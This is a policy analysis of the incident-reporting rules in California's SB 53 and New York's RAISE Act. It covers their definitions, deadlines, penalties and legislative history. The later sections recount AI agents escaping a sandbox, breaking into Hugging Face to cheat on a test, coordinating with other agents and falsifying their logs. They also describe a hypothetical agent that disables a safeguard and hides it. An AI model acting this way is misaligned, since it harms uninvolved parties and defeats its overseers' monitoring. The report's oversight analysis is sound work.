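# Incident reporting and whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: early warning, state capacity and the record so far

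## What are these laws, and what would it mean for them to build state capacity?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose how they manage the risk of large-scale disaster and to report certain safety incidents to a state office. Their full names are the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Illinois has a similar law, but Congress has not passed one.

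California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. She signed an amending law containing the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

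Both laws require the larger developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit the most serious risks. Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) in New York. The larger developers also send these offices a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report dangers, while the final text of the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

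### Which models and companies the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its final text, use almost identical definitions. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, has general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

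Computing power is only a proxy for danger, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can estimate the computing power a model will need before training begins, whereas test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public only after release. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, had earlier used the same computing threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The revenue threshold is meant to spare smaller firms the heavier duties, though the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk as well and require further legislation.

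The term that settles most questions of scope is catastrophic risk. Under both statutes it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute materially to harm on a certain scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars' worth of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

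- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some risks fall outside the definition even when they meet the numerical thresholds. Neither statute counts lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model made no material contribution, or information from a model that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property loss. The harm must also come from a single incident, so one autonomous theft of $1.2 billion would meet the threshold, but twelve unconnected thefts of $100 million each would not.

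Developers report critical safety incidents rather than catastrophic risks as such. These incidents are limited to four kinds of event, three of which count only if harm has already happened.

### The problem the channels address

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, a means of shutting their models down, and clearer liability for harm. Newsom instead asked a group of academics for advice, and their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that asked companies for transparency but left out regulatory control.

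The academics built their advice around the "evidence dilemma", a term used in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts. Governments that act early on weak evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence and capabilities jump suddenly, society may be unprepared or mitigation may no longer be possible. Bommasani and colleagues placed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which the evidence was growing but still unclear. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm could come within months.

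The dilemma is worse because developers have more of the existing evidence than outsiders do. Developers run the tests, watch their models at work inside the company and know which safeguards failed, while outsiders see what the companies choose to publish. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on their public disclosures, gave them an average of 47% for transparency about risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with the tobacco and oil industries, whose internal research was ahead of what the public and legislators knew, but said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

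Their answer was "trust but verify". A government following this approach accepts that developers understand their own technology best and lets them design their own safety practices, but arranges independent checks on their claims. Disclosure alone does not provide these checks. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability that often needs separate verification, and the instruments they list include outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events. The approach is also meant to ease the dilemma over time, because each disclosure and report adds to the evidence that could support a later, firmer rule.

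An incident report is the company's own account, and it reaches the state only if the company notices the event, classifies it as reportable and files the report. Incident reporting therefore relies on trusting the company as much as on verifying what it does. An employee's disclosure does not depend on management's judgement, which makes it the main check on what a company fails to report or describes too favourably. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but outsiders will seldom see what happens on a developer's own servers.

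By late 2026 the evidence of risk was stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53, reported that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns": models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The study still described the same dilemma, because AI is changing so fast that rules made too early are likely to miss their target, while waiting too long is harmful.

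### Five parts of state capacity

State capacity is a government's practical ability to know what is happening and to act on it. It is useful to separate this ability into information, staff and expertise, money, legal powers, and routines, because a law can provide one without the others.

The direct output of these channels is information: incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, and disclosures by employees. Its value depends on when it arrives. For early warning, officials need to learn of a danger while there is still time to prevent the worst of it, so they need to hear about near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) as well as disasters.

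A state needs staff with the expertise to understand the reports it receives. An official who receives a technical account of a model deceiving its developer has to judge whether the behavior is an oddity or a serious warning sign, and most of the people able to judge that work for AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues named the capacity to monitor and investigate as one of the main challenges for any reporting system and said it requires a continuing commitment of people and resources.

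A state needs money to pay those people. The same paper cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the federal cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. There are far fewer frontier developers to oversee, so a state's costs should be far lower, but they will not be zero. New York will charge large frontier developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering the RAISE Act. SB 53 contains no such levy.

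Legal powers determine what a government may do once it knows something. They range from asking a follow-up question, to writing new rules and seeking penalties, to ordering a company to stop. Without such powers, an office with excellent information can warn other people but cannot compel a developer to do anything.

Routines are duties that recur regardless of who holds office. They matter in California right now because Newsom is about to hand over to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. SB 53 requires Cal OES and the attorney general to publish anonymized, aggregated reports each year from 1 January 2027. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine who must report, still fit the technology. That review does not cover the list of critical safety incidents,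 so California has no standing procedure for reconsidering what developers must report. New York's law leaves more room for revision, since the DFS office must include any recommended updates to the law in its own yearly report, which begins in 2028, and may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

### A base for later powers, or a formality

One hypothesis is that states will build on these channels. On this view, even before anyone files an important report, a modest first law defines terms, names an office to contact, gets companies used to answering to a government, and gives legislators something concrete to amend. A narrow duty would then be a sensible start. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms because reporting systems in other fields had used criteria so broad that important reports were lost among unimportant ones. Their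 condition was that the agency review what it receives and widen the criteria when it finds gaps. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly call SB 53 a critical first step that will inform later policy, but add that California must still ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

If this is right, then within a few years developers should be reporting events that the public has not yet heard of, and employees should be using the protected routes. Officials would ask for more detail and pass reports on to agencies that can act. The receiving offices would hire people and keep their budgets under a new governor. Legislators would lengthen the list of reportable events in response to the reports received, and would give the same offices new tasks. There is already some movement of this kind. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,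 Anthropic releases* reports that experts advising Newsom in November 2026 recommended that California widen incident reporting, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. These are proposals, and legislators cannot introduce bills on them before 7 December. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a lawyers' guide, describes two California laws of September 2026 on AI auditors as building on SB 53.

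Such signs can mislead, because a later law can follow an earlier one without depending on it. The advisers met after newspapers had covered a series of break-ins by AI agents, including the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and a governor could have learned about those from the press. The base hypothesis gains real support only if officials used information from the channels, or if the existing definitions and offices made a later measure quicker or stronger than it would otherwise have been.

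The rival hypothesis is that the channels are a formality that companies and officials rarely use, and that they reassure people without good reason. One reason to think so is the high bar for reporting. If a duty to report mostly applies after people have died, it won't produce warnings when they would be most useful. Companies may also fail to report what they should. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions, and they discuss the charge of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure as a substitute for change. A weak law can also discourage stronger ones. *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) argued that Newsom's working group had in effect stalled efforts to make AI companies legally liable for harm, and that legislators might now expect a veto of any new attempt. Stein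 and Harris were criticizing the working group's report, which was published before SB 53 passed, but a statute could have the same effect if it lets a governor say the matter is in hand.

Business opponents also questioned the law's usefulness, but from the opposite direction. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that SB 53 would make developers spend time and resources on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The hackings of 2026 have made it harder to call those risks hypothetical. They do less to address the concern about misdirected effort, because the law's reporting duty did not cover them.

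If the formality hypothesis is right, we would expect few or no incident reports even in years when companies and journalists disclose dangerous events by other means. Any reports would arrive after the press coverage. Employees with concerns would go to reporters or post online. Jobs in the receiving offices would stay vacant, and the annual reports would be late or nearly empty. The clearest sign of false reassurance would be a company or official citing the lack of incident reports as proof that the models are safe, or a legislature declining to pass a stronger bill, arguing that SB 53 already deals with the problem.

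A lack of incident reports is weak evidence by itself. It could mean that nothing reportable happened, that dangerous things happened below the reporting threshold, or that a company kept quiet about an event it should have reported. Telling these apart requires some independent knowledge of what happened inside the companies, but SB 53 exempts individual incident reports and employee disclosures from the California Public Records Act. Outsiders therefore depend on the yearly summaries, what officials choose to say, and the companies' own accounts of their failures.

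## What must a developer report, to whom and by when?

A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident that involves one of its frontier models. The California Legislature defined the term in SB 53, and New York adopted the same definition almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) shows. Four kinds of event qualify:

- a weight breach, meaning unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
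- catastrophic harm, meaning harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
- a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception, meaning that a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

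Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Their theft, however, meets the statutory definition of a weight breach only once someone is hurt. An injury to one person is enough, and it need not be serious. Property damage does not count for a weight breach or a loss of control.

Purely financial damage is reportable only if it counts as catastrophic harm. The clause gives no figure, but it is most naturally read as requiring harm on the scale set for a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion. On that reading, a developer whose model stole $300 million without injuring anyone would not have to report the theft unless the model had also deceived the developer.

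Deception is the only kind of incident that can give warning before any harm is done, because the other kinds all require harm. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a user or another company, and must do so in a way that defeats the developer's controls or monitoring, so an ordinary false claim to have finished a task doesn't count. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. As the clause is worded, deceiving the developer during a test of some other ability could still count. Neither statute defines "deceptive techniques" or specifies how much extra risk is material, and the developer makes the first judgement on both.

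The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. California's law also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but the RAISE Act does not. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

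### When the clock starts

In California, a developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. SB 53 does not define discovery, so the 15 days could start when the company notices that something is wrong or when it knows that the event meets the definition of a reportable incident, which might be much later.

New York's wording is more exact. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the developer to report to the DFS office within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by postponing its formal finding.

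The clause does not specify which trigger governs when they fall on different days. The act does use "whichever occurs earlier" for renewing the disclosure statements that large frontier developers must file, so a company could argue that the phrase's absence here lets it count the reporting period from its own determination. That reading is probably wrong, because it would leave the reasonable-belief trigger with almost no effect, and the DFS office could settle the point by regulation. Both triggers concern an incident that has already occurred, so a reasonable belief that one is about to occur does not start the reporting period.

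A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines differ. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), when both laws will be in force, an engineer at a large frontier developer notices gaps in the activity logs of an AI agent that it uses for its own programming. At 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March (day 4), investigators establish that the agent's model disabled a safeguard against launching cyberattacks, then deleted log entries to hide this from the company's monitoring. They conclude that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception is reportable even though nobody has been hurt.

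In New York the deadline depends on what the company knew and when. If the facts available on Monday already supported a reasonable belief that the model had deceived its developer in this way, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, a day before the investigators have their answer. But a software fault can also leave gaps in a log, so the belief may well form later in the week. It forms on Friday at the latest, which makes the report due at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March. In California the report is due on 20 March (day 19) if the company discovered the incident when it established the cause, or on 16 March (day 15) if discovery means noticing the first signs. If both states count from the day the cause was established, New York's deadline falls twelve days before California's.

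If a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, both laws set a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If the investigators in the example had found at 9 a.m. on Friday that the agent was inside a hospital's systems and endangering patients, the company would have had until 9 a.m. on Saturday to alert such an agency.

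This first call need not go to the office that collects incident reports. *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the example of a developer that detects that its model helped to make a bioweapon. It explains that law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES. The analysis treats the call as an addition to the 15-day report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* likewise concludes that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to the DFS office within 72 hours.

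The 24-hour reporting duty applies only when the danger comes from a critical safety incident, and most events count as one only after someone has been hurt. If a developer loses control of a model that is threatening lives but has not yet injured anyone or deceived the developer, neither law requires a report within 24 hours.

### What the report contains and who can see it

In both states, the developer must report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The developer does not have to explain the cause, identify the people affected, describe its response or hand over logs. If it learns more after filing, it may send an amended report but does not have to.

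New York has more ways than California to get further details about an incident. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending law that contains the final RAISE Act, lets the DFS office consider requiring further information after an incident. It also requires each large frontier developer to name three contacts to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies. SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to add items to the report.

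Members of the public can file reports too. Cal OES's web page for the reporting system, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where they and developers can submit reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review public ones, and the DFS office will have the same choice. The statutes require the same four items in every report, whoever files it. An outsider who suspects that a model deceived its developer would therefore have to explain why the event qualifies, usually without access to the records that would prove it.

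Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's Legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Officials in both states may share incident reports with other parts of government. In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's DFS office may send one to any other governmental entity, weighing factors such as the incident's severity and whether the danger continues. That wording is broad enough to include another state's government, which California's list does not mention. The New York office must consider sending reports to the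 state attorney general, and it may, but need not, take into account the risks that California officials must consider.

Outsiders will see Cal OES's yearly anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists 1 January 2027 as the first due date, with further ones each year to 2038. The statute requires only that Cal OES send the report to the Legislature and the governor, although the Assembly committee described it as something Cal OES would publish. Because the report covers incidents that the office has "reviewed", it need not include a public tip that nobody examined. Anonymity could also make the report vague, since so few companies train frontier models that a detailed account of one incident might identify the developer.

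### Penalties and enforcement

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so Cal OES cannot fine a company that files late. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers a far smaller share.

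New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The DFS office can itself impose penalties of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. It cannot impose these penalties for missed incident reports. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue.

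In each state, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report a critical safety incident by the same deadline as larger developers, but the statute sets no penalty if it fails to do so.

### Internal-use risk summaries

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models inside the company. Unlike incident reports, these internal-use risk summaries are required even when nothing has gone wrong.

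The summaries close a gap in the public disclosures. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but both laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company could use a powerful model internally for months, to write code or help train its successor, without having to publish a report on it. The Assembly committee considered the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

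The default interval is three months. In California a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs Cal OES in writing, while in New York the DFS office must agree to the change. A California developer could therefore adopt a slower schedule without approval, though the attorney general might dispute whether it was reasonable.

The summaries may lack substance, because neither law specifies how a developer should assess the risk or how detailed a summary must be, and the state doesn't receive the underlying assessment. Developers do have some indirect incentive to assess the risk properly. Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and it can face a penalty if it breaks that framework.

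California's handling rules make the summaries harder to use than incident reports. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute does not tell the office to review the summaries, and its sharing clause covers incident reports and employee disclosures but does not mention the summaries. California's yearly report also covers only incidents. New York's law expressly lets the DFS office share the summaries with other government entities, and the office may include in its yearly report any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, subject to limits that protect trade secrets and security.

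The table compares the main duties in the two laws.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report incidents | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, for models with a link to New York |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | DFS office |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
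| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Contents of a report | Four items | The same four items; the office may consider requiring more |
| Internal-use risk summary (large frontier developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed by the office |
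| Sharing of incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any other governmental entity |
| Sharing of internal-use risk summaries | No express provision | Any other governmental entity |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
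| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Either office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. After Hochul signed the final text, lawyers at Davis Polk noted that no such rule existed yet.

### How California narrowed the duty

The harm requirement came late in the drafting of SB 53. The same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analyzed an earlier text for a hearing on 16 July 2025. That text would have required a developer to report any unauthorized access to its model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Deception of the developer was reportable without proof that it had increased catastrophic risk, and a loss of control was reportable if it damaged property. The definition of catastrophic risk covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so losses from a linked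 series of thefts could have counted together.

The July text would have directed incident reports to the attorney general and required large developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risk on their websites. The committee proposed amendments that added the 24-hour duty, the yearly public summary and, from 2030, annual independent audits of whether developers were following their safety protocols.

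The committee's second analysis lists amendments made by September that limited certain critical safety incidents to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced publication of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries to Cal OES. Legislators also dropped the audits and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Other changes expanded the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50 and adding the incident report's fourth item, on internal use. SB 53's whistleblower chapter keeps part of the wider approach to incidents. It has its own definition of critical safety incident, which includes a weight breach that causes only property damage.

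The committee said only that legislators made these narrowing amendments to address opponents' concerns. Three business associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, welcomed the amendments but wanted further changes. In a joint letter, they argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that businesses should have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that cybercriminals or foreign adversaries might try to obtain them from Cal OES.

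The statute partly addresses the worry about incomplete facts, because the initial report is short and a developer may amend it later. The security concern is stronger, since a collection of summaries describing the weak points of several companies' most advanced models would be valuable to an attacker. That is a reason to keep the summaries confidential, but it does not justify a company's failure to tell the state that its model was stolen.

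The better argument for requiring harm is that an office that receives too many minor reports may miss the important ones, which is why Bommasani and colleagues favored starting with tight criteria. An injury is also easier to recognize than a dangerous near miss, so companies and officials have less to argue about. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported SB 53, defended the compromise on broader grounds. It conceded that the bill was not perfect but argued that common disclosure rules would stop competition from pushing companies to cut back their safety programs.

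The main objection to the harm requirement is that it conflicts with the system's purpose. The committee's September analysis describes that purpose as finding and mitigating potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes, and the Legislature's findings say that timely reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". If someone steals a model's weights, officials could do the most good before the thief uses them, but the developer has no duty to report the theft during that period. Legislators could have excluded minor events by requiring evidence of serious danger, as New York's first version did, instead of actual injury.

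### New York's move to the same definition

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "safety incident", and Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves the wording. The term covered any known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways the Act listed. It also covered four lesser kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting autonomously without a user's request; the theft or escape of its weights, or unauthorized access to them; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorized use of the model. A developer would have had to report a theft of weights that gave such evidence even if nobody had been hurt.

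Hochul signed that version on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it with language close to California's. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* quotes her aim of creating a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. A shared definition reduces the burden on companies, which can use one set of internal procedures to decide what is reportable in both states, but it also means that New York adopted California's harm requirement. The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

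New York's governor had proposed adopting California's 15-day deadline and requiring developers to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators thought this would seriously weaken the bill, and the two sides seemed deadlocked until legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

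An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act already had the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger. Its other trigger was "learning of" an incident, which the final text changed to "a determination". A determination is a more formal step that the company controls, so the reasonable-belief trigger matters more in the final text.

On paper, developers may have been under the broader definition for about a week. Counsel Stack's copy gives it an effective date of 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amending law, which moved the start to January 2027, on 27 March.

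The New York State Senate's statement *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger as protections beyond California's. Under these rules, New York officials will learn sooner about the same four kinds of event that California covers. If a company believes its model's weights have been stolen but nobody has been hurt, the faster deadline makes no difference, because neither state requires it to report the theft alone.

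## Which dangerous events fall outside the duty to report?

Neither law requires a developer to report the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. A Cal OES official said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The RAISE Act uses the same definition of a reportable incident, so it would not have required a report either, had it been in force.

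### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. The agents got out and carried out some 17,600 hacking actions online between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for something that would help them cheat on the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other messages, and that about 700 joined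 the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without outside help and disclosed it on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own test was the source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and it announced this the next day. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agents had reached OpenAI customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

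### Why the harm-based categories do not apply

The lack of any known injury rules out two of the four kinds of critical safety incident. A weight breach is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so it makes no difference what the agents may have seen on Hugging Face's servers. The same condition applies to a loss of control, whether or not this event was one. In everyday language OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but when legislators questioned John Lindsay, who works on strategic security at the company, on 10 August, he declined to classify the event until OpenAI had finished its investigation. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings that depend on factors such as whether the model was pursuing the objective it was given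 and whether humans could contain its actions.

The incident comes closer to catastrophic harm, at least in type. The listed routes to a catastrophe include a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what the agents did. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

That leaves a wide range of serious conduct below the threshold. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, it would likely be a criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. When a frontier model does the same thing on its own, SB 53 requires a report only if the model injures someone, causes a catastrophe or deceives its developer in the way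 the statute describes.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Deception is the only category that could have applied, because it is reportable without any injury or damage. Public accounts tend to omit it or describe it too narrowly. The Assembly's background paper listed only incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED gave a similar list and added that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local also described reportable incidents in general as ones that happen outside an evaluation. In the statute, the exception for evaluations applies only to deception. If a model injured someone after its developer lost control of it during a test, the developer would have to report the incident.

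Even within the deception clause, the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The company could argue that by running a hacking test it invited the agents to defeat any barriers they met, including its own. But getting past a barrier is different from deceiving the people who monitor it, and OpenAI had not asked the agents to leave the sandbox or attack a real company. An earlier case is closer to what the exception seems meant for. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from its isolated environment and send word once it was out. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

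The best evidence of deception comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated with OpenAI's permission alongside another research group, Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to learn what their agents have done, so a false entry is deceptive in the ordinary sense. Exploiting a software flaw is not deceptive in itself, and leaving messages where people may not look is closer to concealment. The clause also requires that the model's purpose in using deception be "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. If the agents changed the logs only to get a better test score, OpenAI could say that this purpose was missing, but that would be a fine distinction, because OpenAI was running the test and relied on the results.

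The hardest question is whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The argument that it did is that a model able to carry out a cyberattack on its own is harder to stop if it can also falsify the records its developer relies on. Lindsay told legislators that the incident was a real-world example of AI carrying out such an attack from beginning to end without human direction.

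OpenAI can reasonably point to Lindsay's statement that three unusual conditions had come together: an improvised channel between test runs, an unusually persistent internal prototype, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. He said these did not represent how OpenAI normally deploys its models. But the statutory definition covers risk from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it. The company could also argue that an intrusion with modest losses does not show that a billion-dollar loss has become much more likely. The statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

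On the public evidence, the evaluation exception probably does not apply and the faked logs probably count as deception. OpenAI's case for not reporting therefore rests mainly on the question of risk. The law is vague enough on that question that a penalty would be hard to obtain. A cautious company could still have filed a report, since SB 53 does not penalize developers for reporting events that turn out not to qualify.

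### What state officials said

At a joint hearing of the Assembly's cybersecurity and privacy committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, said that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to businesses' production systems. He called these the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models acting on their own to break into the live systems of uninvolved parties. He said the state knew about them through voluntary public disclosures, not through mandatory reports.

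Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had arrived through the SB 53 portal. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He gave no number of reports.

Snow did not say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan had already told the hearing that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and her follow-up question seems to have covered the computing and revenue thresholds as well as the casualty and damage figures. A longer list of reportable incidents would help if Snow meant the level of harm, but not if the models had used too little computing power to count as frontier models. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, raised this second problem when she said that one of the models in her company's own incidents was not a frontier model and asked whether the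 threshold should be lower. Neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned deception in this exchange, and METR did not publish its findings until late August.

Bauer-Kahan complained that the law left "gaping holes" in the information the state needs to manage a serious cyberattack, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A company that doesn't report an event below the threshold is complying, so the law could leave such holes even if every company obeys it. Legislators cannot tell from a lack of reports alone whether companies are complying. Snow said that the state's cybersecurity center, which is part of Cal OES, had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations since the incidents.

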